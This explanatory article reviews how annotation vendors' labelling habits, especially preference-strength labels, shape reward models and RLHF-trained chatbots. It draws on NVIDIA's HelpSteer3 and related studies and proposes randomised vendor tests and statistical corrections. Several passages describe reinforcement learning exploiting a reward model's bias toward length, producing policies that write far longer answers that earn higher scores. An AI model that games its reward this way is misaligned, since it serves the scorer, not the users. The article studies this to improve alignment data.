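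Most of this comes from length. When both answers are concise, the English model picks the correct one 84.6% of the time and the Multilingual model 84.7%. When the wrong answer is longer, the English model's accuracy falls by 24.8 points, to 59.8%, while the Multilingual model's falls by only 6.4, to 78.3%. Adding formatting to the longer wrong answer lowers accuracy by another 4.9 points for the English model and 1.6 for the Multilingual model.

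Averaged over the three kinds of hard item, these win rates are 63.5% for the English model and 78.3% for the Multilingual one, an even wider gap than in the table. NVIDIA may have weighted the subjects differently in the two calculations.

RM-Bench is in English, but the Multilingual subset contains no English. The Multilingual model's resistance to length might therefore be partly due to language, if a preference for long answers learned in Chinese or Korean carries over only weakly to English.

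Neither vendor's labels were better in every respect. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, the English model scored 73.7% and the Multilingual model 69.4%.

### What the policies learned to write

NVIDIA then used each reward model to train a policy, again starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For comparison, it trained a third policy with an older NVIDIA reward model based on HelpSteer2. The table shows results on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored by GPT-4 Turbo, and on Arena Hard.

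| Reward model used | Characters per answer, MT Bench | MT Bench score | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,828 | 8.29 | 62.4 |
| English | 6,920 | 9.24 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 1,830 | 8.81 | 69.8 |
| Older, from HelpSteer2 | 2,310 | 9.04 | 80.7 |

The policy trained with the English reward model writes almost four times as much as the starting model and uses 6.6 headings per answer, up from 0.7. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, it explains the notation, supplies a tune called "Misty Morn", goes through it line by line, recommends software and gives tips for composing. The policy trained with the Multilingual reward model answers the same request with a tune and a few sentences about it.

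The longer answers also got the best scores. That could mean users would like them, or that the AI judge is biased toward length, as the reward model is.

The annotators' preference for length was much milder. In the General subset, the answers they chose were on average only 8.7% longer than the ones they rejected. Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning exploited this preference, so the policy wrote answers far longer than is typical of the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning could amplify a small difference between two vendors' labels in the same way.

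### Did strength cause the difference?

Wang and colleagues blame the annotators' preference for length, not the strength of their labels. They also trained separate reward models on each of Scale AI's subsets and on HelpSteer2, so readers can compare the two explanations.

| Training data | Standard deviation of labels | How much longer the chosen answers were | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
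| General | 2.04 | 8.7% | 67.5% |
| STEM | 2.06 | 10.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | 1.92 | 19.4% | 52.2% |
| Multilingual | 1.70 | 3.6% | 80.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1.72 | Not reported | 64.5% |

Accuracy on hard items generally falls as the length difference grows. Code has the largest difference and by far the lowest accuracy, while Multilingual has the smallest difference and the highest accuracy. The only exception is the order of General and STEM, which are close on both measures.

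Label strength does not explain well why some reward models score long answers too highly. If strong labels caused this, the model trained on Code should do better than those trained on General and STEM, and the model trained on HelpSteer2 should do about as well as the one trained on Multilingual. But the HelpSteer2 model, which was trained on hedged labels, does worse on hard items than the General and STEM models.

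The HelpSteer2 result is especially useful because the training runs were similar. NVIDIA used the same learning rate for the HelpSteer2, STEM and Multilingual models and trained them for 60, 60 and 70 steps. The two models with hedged labels scored 64.5% and 80.0%, and the model with strong labels scored between them.

Results also vary within one vendor's data. The three models trained on single Scale AI subsets differ by up to 18 points on hard items, twice the difference between the English and Multilingual models. Even models trained on the same dataset can score very differently. NVIDIA's older reward model, which was also trained on HelpSteer2 but used an older base model and a different training recipe, scored only 48.0%.

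Results from NVIDIA's generative reward models, which write a critique before scoring an answer, give another reason to doubt the strength explanation. In training, their reward fell by one point for every step between the preference strength they predicted and the one in the data, so copying each vendor's habits directly raised their reward. Yet on hard items the English version scored 72.1% and the Multilingual version 75.1%, a gap of only three points.

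### Where the preference for length came from

If length is the main cause, the vendors could still be responsible, since their annotators chose the longer answers. But NVIDIA's instructions probably explain some of that preference, at least in Code, where NVIDIA told annotators to check that programs had enough comments, which make an answer longer.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that many annotators of the General subset were beginners in the topics they judged and so welcomed extra explanation. That would be an effect of recruitment, but NVIDIA set the entry requirements and asked for no particular expertise for that subset. Stronger models may also write longer answers, in which case annotators who cared only about quality would still choose longer answers more often.

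A policy's formatting follows the preference data less closely than its response length does. In the Multilingual subset, the chosen answers had over three times as many headings as the rejected ones and 76.5% more bold text. Both differences were larger than in any Scale AI subset. The policy trained with the Multilingual reward model began using more headings, but its use of bold text stayed the same or fell. Average differences between chosen and rejected answers evidently don't determine everything a reward model learns.

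### How strength could still matter

Under NVIDIA's guidelines, annotators who consider two answers tied should call the shorter one "slightly better", so this strength label could reflect a preference for shorter answers.

Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are ties of this kind, and the longer answer wins 48 of the other 80. One firm's annotators call those 80 winners "better", which counts double in NVIDIA's loss. Longer answers have a total weight of 48 × 2 = 96, and shorter ones have 32 × 2 + 20 = 84, so the reward model learns to favour length. If another firm's annotators choose the same winners but call them all "slightly better", longer answers have a weight of 48 and shorter ones have 32 + 20 = 52, so the model learns to favour brevity.

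The effect is small in this invented example, with a reward gap of 0.13 in favour of longer answers at the first firm and 0.08 in favour of shorter ones at the second. But reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference, and NVIDIA has published nothing that rules this mechanism out.

Someone could test this by retraining the English reward model on the same pairs with every strength set to 1. If the new model still lost about 25 points when the wrong answer was longer, the strength labels couldn't be the main cause. NVIDIA released the dataset under an open licence, and the original training took only 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

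### The policies had different training too

Comparing the two policies is harder than comparing the reward models, because NVIDIA used different settings for them:

| Reward model used | Learning rate | Training steps | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0000002 | 430 | English subsets |
| Multilingual | 0.0000005 | 90 | Multilingual subset |
| Older, from HelpSteer2 | 0.0000005 | 100 | HelpSteer2 |

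The policy trained with the English reward model had almost five times as many steps as the one trained with the Multilingual model, so training had more time to push it toward longer answers, which earn higher rewards. NVIDIA tried the higher learning rate with the English reward model, but training collapsed around step 140. NVIDIA saved a copy of the policy every five steps, so measuring answer length at step 90 of that run would give a much fairer comparison.

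The older reward model is a closer match for the Multilingual one, because the policies trained with them had the same learning rate and about the same number of steps. Both reward models also learned from hedged labels. Training with the older one made the policy's answers on MT Bench 26% longer, while training with the Multilingual one hardly changed their length. Something other than preference strength must explain the difference, perhaps the reward models' training recipes or the language of the prompts.

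### Confidence about disputed answers

Reward models can also misjudge preference strength by clearly favouring one answer even when people disagree about which is better. This error has little to do with how any annotator uses "much".

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), using the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and measured the reward gaps on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The figures below are for a HelpSteer2 model trained to predict combined helpfulness ratings.

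| What the annotators thought | Average reward gap |
|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Most saw a tie | 0.86 |
| They disagreed about the winner | 1.22 |
| They disagreed, with clear preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

When people held clear and opposite preferences, the gap between the two answers' rewards was 85% of the gap for pairs on which people agreed. If the opposite views had cancelled out, the gap would have been near zero. A policy trained on these rewards would gain almost as much from satisfying one side of a disagreement as from writing an answer that everyone prefers.

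This matters for vendors because length is one of the things annotators disagree about. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disagreements and found that differing preferences for detail played a part in 44% of those from HelpSteer2 and 38% of those from MultiPref. If one firm's training leads annotators to favour longer answers in such cases, the reward model may learn to prefer length as confidently as it learns to prefer correct facts.

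Their measure of disagreement depends on preference strength, however, because it excludes pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or saw a tie. A firm whose annotators hedge would therefore appear to have fewer disputes than one whose annotators state stronger preferences, even if annotators at both firms disagreed about the winner equally often.

### Do stated strengths improve a reward model?

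If strength labels carried a lot of information that choices lack, training reward models on them should improve the models. ResponseRank's gain from stated strength was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people's own statements of strength are noisy. The method also needs both "slight" and "clear" labels from the same annotator to form a ranking, so an imbalance between the two limited how many rankings it could use.

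In one control experiment, they replaced the real strengths with random ones, and on MultiPref's own test pairs the resulting model still beat the plain Bradley–Terry model trained for the same three rounds. The ranking loss apparently helps by preventing overfitting, even when the strengths are meaningless. An improvement from a strength-based method therefore doesn't prove that the labels were informative, unless the researchers also test the method with scrambled labels. On RewardBench 2, the random strengths gave no such benefit.

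ResponseRank also can't reveal a vendor effect, because it compares strengths only within one annotator's labels. If everyone at a firm used "clear" too readily, these comparisons would remove most of the effect of that habit. That helps in training, but it means the experiment tested whether strength is informative rather than whether differences between firms do harm.

Other results are mixed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* added labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual answers. This changed the average score across four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size.

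Preference strength helped more in *Graded Preference Optimization for Limb-Motion Captioning* (2026), which used preferences graded by severity to train models to describe body movements. The paper tested an adapted version of DPO with a strength margin, a strength weight, both, or neither. For one of the three models, using both raised the main score from 19.66 to 23.06, while using either alone added less than half a point. The margin did better than the weight on all three models, whereas NVIDIA found the opposite for its reward models.

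Many claims about the value of preference strength don't concern annotators' labels. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that two earlier methods for using preference strength took it from a reward model trained on ordinary choices. It also notes that annotators often find it hard to put a number on quality.

### Changing the labels but not the answers

Keeping the answers fixed and changing only the labels is a better way to find out what reward models inherit. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) did this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs in a preference dataset from Anthropic. The experiment used two small models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

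Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but its average reward gap was much more sensitive. The gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for the larger model. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss a change in the labels that had considerably shrunk the reward gaps.

The effect of swapping labels also depended on the pair. Wu found that swapping the 30% of labels on pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Vendors are most likely to disagree about pairs with small gaps, though a real difference in taste would reverse only some of those labels.

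The damaged reward models also relied more on length. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half of the labels were wrong, so that the choices carried no information. Noisy labels could therefore also make a reward model favour long answers. They probably don't explain the English model, since it was as accurate as the Multilingual one when both answers were concise.

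To see how such errors affect the final answers, Wu used a language model to generate 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then used the reward models to select the best. When half of the training labels were swapped, the selected answers scored no higher than random ones on the reward model trained on clean labels. Yet the scores from the model trained on the swapped labels kept rising as the number of answers to choose from increased.

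Wu also had 50 people recruited through Prolific judge pairs from the same dataset. They agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators in the original project. The Prolific recruits and the original annotators worked years apart and under different conditions, so this isn't a clean comparison of vendors.

All of these tests concern direction, not strength.

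### Who rates, and on what scale

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer to the question of how labelling firms affect the data, because they varied both the people and the rating scale. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, they asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity. Each person rated only five answers from a shared pool of 1,761, so different groups didn't rate exactly the same ones.

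The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings showed more than those trained on Black participants'. The differences ranged from 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. So the choice of raters can affect a policy even when they rate material from the same pool.

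They also took one set of toxicity ratings and merged the five points into three, then into two.

| Version of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five points | 0.242 |
| Three points | 0.225 |
| Two points | 0.198 |

Reducing the ratings to two points lost about 18% of the benefit. Some of the loss may be due to having less data, because the two-point version left out neutral ratings.

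Combining several people's ratings made a bigger difference. Averaging them gave a reduction of 0.229, while taking the majority's rating gave 0.158. Both methods leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the gap. Unlike a majority vote, the average reflects how strongly the minority disagreed.

This is the best evidence so far that graded ratings can change a policy's behaviour, but the participants rated single answers and no vendor trained them. Also, the results were scored by an AI model, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

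In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people to compare paths through a simple grid world by one of two rules, then had them judge 50 pairs and learned reward functions from their choices. The choices did not include preference strength. A similar experiment with two vendors' training courses and chatbot answers would directly test the link between training and reward models.

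### The links from vendor to policy

A vendor's labelling habits can affect a chatbot's answers only through several stages, and the evidence is much stronger for some stages than for others.

| Link | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two vendors give different strengths to the same pairs | Plausible, untested | HelpSteer3's vendors labelled different pairs |
| Different choices on the same pairs change the reward model | Shown | Wu's swapped labels |
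| Different strengths with the same winners change the reward model | Follows from the loss functions, but no one has tested it with real vendors | NVIDIA's comparison of losses |
| A reward model's taste for length passes to the policy | Shown, but the size of the effect is uncertain | NVIDIA's three policies |
| Different raters change the policy | Shown for demographic groups | Ali and colleagues |
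| A vendor's strength habits change the policy | Untested | None |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that distortions caused by annotators' working conditions may persist through reward modelling and later training.

Outsiders can't easily look for the whole effect in commercial chatbots. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. If a chatbot's answers became longer after its developer changed vendors, outsiders would see the change in length but probably wouldn't know about the new vendor.

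## How to detect and correct vendor differences

NVIDIA could have tested its guess about Scale AI and Translated with fewer than a tenth of the labels it released in HelpSteer3. It would have needed to randomly assign answer pairs from one pool to the two vendors and keep everything else the same, which is the hard part.

### A randomised test

1. Draw one pool of answer pairs in a language that both vendors can staff, and randomise which answer comes first.
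2. Send a random portion of the pairs to both vendors, and divide the rest between them at random.
3. Give both vendors the same rating scale and written guidelines, and don't change either until the test ends.
4. Within each vendor, assign pairs to annotators at random.
5. Save every label before any filtering, with the date, the project and a code for the annotator.
6. Choose the main measure in advance, such as the share of labels that are "better" or "much better".

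Freezing the guidelines goes against normal practice. *SAM 3* (2025), a paper on a Meta model that finds objects in images, describes weekly meetings with the labelling vendor, a shared spreadsheet for answering its questions, and frequent updates to the guidelines. These practices probably improved the labels, but in a test, one vendor might ask what "slightly" means and get an answer that the other never sees. The developer should send every clarification to both vendors or to neither.

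Survey researchers call random assignment of respondents to interviewers an interpenetrated design. It is rare in face-to-face surveys because, as *Determinants of unit nonresponse in multi-mode data collection* explains, it is expensive and hard to organise. A developer can send an answer pair to any annotator in the world at no extra cost, so it has much less reason not to assign pairs at random.

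Even a partial overlap would help. In *Interviewer effects on non-response propensity in longitudinal surveys*, some interviewers worked in more than one area and some areas had more than one interviewer, which was enough for a statistical model to separate interviewer effects from area effects.

Comparing two vendors' labels on the same pairs shows where their judgements differ. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) made this kind of comparison between crowdworkers and experts using MultiPref, in which two people from each group judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts did too, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' labels still produced the same ranking of the six language models, so a developer who compared only the rankings would have missed these disagreements.

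Some of those reversals may be due to chance. Suppose 70% of crowdworkers and 70% of experts prefer answer A to answer B. If two people from each group compare the answers, and the two in each group agree with each other, the groups will still prefer different answers 26% of the time. MultiPref has only two experts per comparison, so nobody can check how often two pairs of experts would contradict each other. In a vendor test, at least two annotators at each firm should label every shared comparison, so that the developer can measure disagreement between firms against disagreement within them.

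### Varying the training within one vendor

To isolate the effect of training, the developer would have one vendor recruit annotators, then randomly assign them to two courses. The courses would use the same guidelines, but one would teach annotators to call a one-point difference in helpfulness "slightly better" and the other to call it "better". The two groups would need separate chat rooms and randomly assigned reviewers.

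Everyone should also label some pairs before the course starts, because a course can change the labels by removing people. Suppose the whole group begins with 50% strong labels ("better" or "much better"), and those who pass one of the courses later give 60%. If the people who passed were already giving 58% before the course, their own labelling rose by only 2 points, and the other 8 points came from failing annotators who gave fewer strong labels.

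### How many labels the test needs

Suppose one vendor's annotators give strong labels 50% of the time and the other's give them 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent labels needed from each vendor is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Labels from the same annotator aren't independent, because some people choose "much" more readily than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between annotators. If it is 0.05 and each annotator gives 50 labels, the number of labels required per vendor rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about 5,400.

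| Labels per annotator | Labels per vendor | Annotators per vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,300 | 226 |
| 50 | 5,400 | 108 |
| 200 | 17,100 | 85 |

Asking the same people for more labels soon stops helping, because the developer needs at least 78 annotators per vendor however many labels each person gives. Having both vendors label the same pairs reduces the requirement only modestly, because it doesn't reduce the differences between people. If the two vendors' labels for a pair have a correlation of 0.5, sharing every pair lowers the requirement from 108 annotators to about 92.

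The intraclass correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. If it were 0.10, the test would need about 9,200 labels per vendor, so a developer should estimate the correlation in a pilot first.

A pilot might be enough to detect a difference between vendors, because the Code and Multilingual labels in HelpSteer3 differed by the equivalent of far more than five percentage points. Detecting a difference between 40% and 60% takes only about 325 labels per vendor. If each annotator labels 50, that is seven people per vendor, so one unusual annotator could distort the result, and 20 or 30 people would be safer.

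### Why two vendors aren't enough

A test of two vendors can show that they differ, but it provides almost no information about how much vendors differ in general. If their shares of strong labels are five points apart, the estimated standard deviation across vendors is 3.5 points. If vendors' shares are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 1.6 points to more than 100, which is too wide to be useful for shares that can only range from 0 to 100%. With ten vendors and the same estimate, the interval would be about 2.4 to 6.5 points.

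A vendor's labels can also change from project to project, as Scale AI's did between HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. A developer choosing a long-term supplier would need to repeat the test on several projects, or it might mistake one project manager's habits for the firm's.

### Correcting the labels

A developer that finds a difference between vendors could adapt the loss function from Afsharrad and colleagues to learn separate cut points for each vendor. The reward model would then treat "better" as a smaller quality gap when it comes from a firm that gives strong labels readily than when it comes from one that gives them sparingly.

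This works if both vendors' pairs have the same spread of quality gaps, which random assignment ensures. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the shares of "slightly better" labels in the invented example imply that B's annotators need a gap about 2.7 times as large as A's before they choose a stronger label. In practice, analysts estimate cut points together with the other effects in the model instead of calculating them directly from the shares, as *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) explains.

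Careless annotation can lead this method to make the wrong correction. The random errors that made vendor A's labels look stronger in the cut-point model would lower the estimate of A's upper cut point from 1.2 to 1.07. The method would then correct A's labels as if its annotators chose strong labels more readily, when they had actually made random errors.

Separate cut points could also give misleading results in HelpSteer3, where each vendor had its own languages. The model could attribute the weak Multilingual labels to cautious annotators even if the answers really were close in quality. Khorasani and colleagues note a similar problem when the spacing between cut points can vary freely from prompt to prompt, because the spacing can then absorb differences in the scale of people's judgements.

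A simpler correction is to rescale the labels. The developer divides each vendor's labels by their standard deviation, so that both sets are equally spread out. For HelpSteer3, this would multiply the Multilingual labels by 1.2 relative to General. Rescaling assumes that the quality gaps between paired answers were equally large in both sets. If NVIDIA was right that the Multilingual prompts were easier, rescaling would erase a real difference and teach the reward model to exaggerate small gaps in Korean and French.

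Rescaling also can't recover distinctions that annotators never made. Vendor A would call about 59% of vendor B's "slightly better" pairs "better", but B's labels don't show which ones.

Anchoring vignettes do not require the vendors' ordinary pairs to be alike. They are fixed examples that everyone rates, and survey researchers use each person's ratings of them to interpret that person's other answers. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, trace the technique to a 2004 paper and add methods for choosing good vignettes. For preference labels, the vignettes would be fixed answer pairs with small, medium and large quality gaps. If an annotator labels one answer in the medium-gap pair "much better", the same label from that annotator on other pairs can mean a medium gap.

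The technique works only if annotators use the scale in the same way for the fixed pairs as for their ordinary work, and everyone sees roughly the same quality gap in each fixed pair. The first condition fails if annotators recognise the fixed pairs as a test and give the label they think a reviewer wants. The second fails if one firm's annotators value length and the winning answer happens to be long, or if translating a pair into Korean makes one answer clumsy. Vendors shouldn't see the fixed pairs in advance, because they could train annotators on them.

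Many-facet Rasch models estimate each annotator's habits and the quality gap of each pair at the same time. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply them to ratings of hate speech. Adapted to preference strength, with k running from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", the model is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = g − α − τ_k

where g is the size of the quality gap, α is the annotator's reluctance to use strong labels and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to label k. Suppose an average annotator, with an α of 0, is equally likely to call a certain pair "better" or "much better". An annotator with an α of 1, choosing between the same two labels, says "much better" only 27% of the time.

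A Rasch model can separate the effect of cautious annotators from the effect of close pairs only if annotators share enough pairs. The hate speech project had 11,143 annotators, and its researchers built the scale on 70 comments that each had more than 200 ratings. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI and Translated labelled no pairs in common, so a Rasch model couldn't put the two firms on one scale.

The basic model also assumes that each annotator is equally reluctant to use strong labels on every kind of pair. Someone who hedges about medicine but not about recipes gets a single average α, which under-corrects their medical labels and over-corrects their recipe labels. The model also gives everyone the same spacing between labels. *VetScore* (2026), which asked annotators to rate the potential harm of claims about animal health, instead estimated separate thresholds for each annotator, which takes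 more labels per person.

The model can also be used to check the scale itself. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted it to ratings from nine language models, some thresholds came out in the wrong order, meaning that a category in the middle of the scale was never the most likely answer. This happened even for a question about violence on which the language models agreed well (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement). If a vendor's annotators jump straight from "slightly better" to "much better", the developer should probably merge two of the labels, even if the agreement score is high.

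The last option is to discard strength and train only on which response won. The evidence that strength improves reward models is mixed, so many developers would lose little by dropping it. But this doesn't correct vendor differences in which response annotators prefer, such as when one firm's annotators favour longer answers. The developer also has to drop strength before filtering, because a rule like NVIDIA's two-point limit uses it to decide which pairs to keep.

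### Measuring quality gaps without strength labels

If nobody assigned the answer pairs to vendors at random, as in HelpSteer3, a developer needs another way to check whether the quality gaps within pairs were similar across vendors. Shen and colleagues compare preference datasets by how similar the two answers in each pair are, using a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers. This method takes little compute and needs no labels, but answers with similar text can differ greatly in quality. For example, replacing "Spain" with "England" in an answer about who won Euro 2024 changes one word and makes the answer wrong.

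Averaging the reward gaps of ten reward models gives a more direct estimate of preference strength. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) lists examples from Anthropic's preference data. The average gap was 9.16 between an answer that refused to give a singer's home address and one that supplied an address. It was 0.003 between two nearly identical questions asked in reply to someone planning a running routine.

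The researchers checked these estimates against GPT-4, which agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, where the reward models on average favoured the rejected answer. The method is evidently good at finding doubtful labels. But the check covered which answer GPT-4 preferred, not how strongly, so it is only indirect evidence that a gap of 6 represents a preference twice as strong as a gap of 3.

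Using such an ensemble to compare vendors would be circular if it had been trained on those vendors' labels. If one firm's annotators favour long answers, for example, reward models trained on their choices will score long answers much higher, and the large score gaps will seem to justify the firm's strong labels. Training ten models instead of one doesn't help, because they would all learn the same bias towards length. The developer would need to train the ensemble on choices from another source that cover both vendors' subjects and languages, using a loss that ignores preference strength.

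Language-model judges look more independent. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared labels from 33 computer science students on 720 pairs with labels from several language models. The models agreed moderately with the students about which answer was better, but poorly about how much better it was. When the researchers asked models directly for a preference and its strength, the best correlations with the students' labels were only 0.2 to 0.25.

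These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable, so the result is a poor guide to what a judge can do now. The students were also not a very reliable standard for comparison, since their weighted kappa with one another was 0.43.

The same study casts some doubt on using people's ratings of single answers as the standard. The students rated each answer on its own, at a different time from when they compared the pair. The difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.55 with their stated preference, compared with 0.90 in HelpSteer2, where annotators gave ratings and preferences in one sitting. The deliberately vague instructions given to the students may partly explain the lower correlation.

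Jha tested three newer judges with 26 to 35 billion parameters, and all of them agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha couldn't test why, but suggests that the judges may have been trained on preferences from paid crowdworkers. If so, a language-model judge could bring back the circularity, since its developer may have bought labels from one of the vendors under test.

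The judges' verdicts also depended on presentation. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, and one judge agreed with itself on only 47% of pairs when just the format of the reply changed. Anyone using a judge to compare vendors should at least show it each pair in both orders and keep the format fixed.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by creating the quality gaps itself. It could take a correct answer, produce versions with one, two and four factual errors, and pair each with the original. The exact size of each gap would still be unknown, but the order would be clear and unaffected by any vendor's taste. If one firm's annotators first rate the original "much better" at two errors and the other's at four, the two groups have different cut points for factual errors. Style and tone would need a separate test.

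### What dataset publishers would need to disclose

Outsiders can do little to detect or correct vendor differences with the data that developers publish. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset page is better than most, and the files include up to three individual labels per pair, with the annotators' reasons. In one example, three people compared two JavaScript programs that scramble a sentence. All three preferred the first, but one called it slightly better and in need of improvement, one called it better, and one called it much better because it followed the instructions "accurately and thoroughly".

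Annotators at the same firm disagreed about how much better one of the two answers was. But the published examples have no annotator codes, so a reader can't tell whether the third annotator says "much better" about everything. The examples also lack dates and the labels that NVIDIA filtered out.

| What to publish | What others could then check |
|---|---|
| Every raw label, including removed ones | Whether filtering created the pattern |
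| Vendor and annotator codes | Whether a whole firm differs or only a few people |
| Date, project and version of the guidelines | Whether labels drifted over time |
| Training examples and answer keys | Whether trainers taught a particular cut point |
| Annotators removed, with reasons | Whether the vendor kept people with one labelling style |
| Pay and review rules | Whether annotators gained by hedging or exaggerating |
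| The model behind each answer | Whether the vendors' pairs were equally far apart |

Research papers often leave out the same details. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined machine learning papers that used Twitter data, and "no information" was among the most common findings for some of its questions about labelling. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, published from 2018 to 2025. Reporting improved over that period. Papers frequently described how they recruited annotators and how much the annotators labelled, but often left out training, pay and the level of agreement.

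Disclosure is possible even though vendors may object that their training material is a trade secret, and annotator codes carry some privacy risk when the files also contain people's written reasons. A publisher can call the firms Vendor 1 and Vendor 2, give the month instead of the day, and release only the part of the answer key that deals with strength. Random annotator codes would add one field to each label in HelpSteer3 and let anyone estimate the intraclass correlation that a vendor test depends on.
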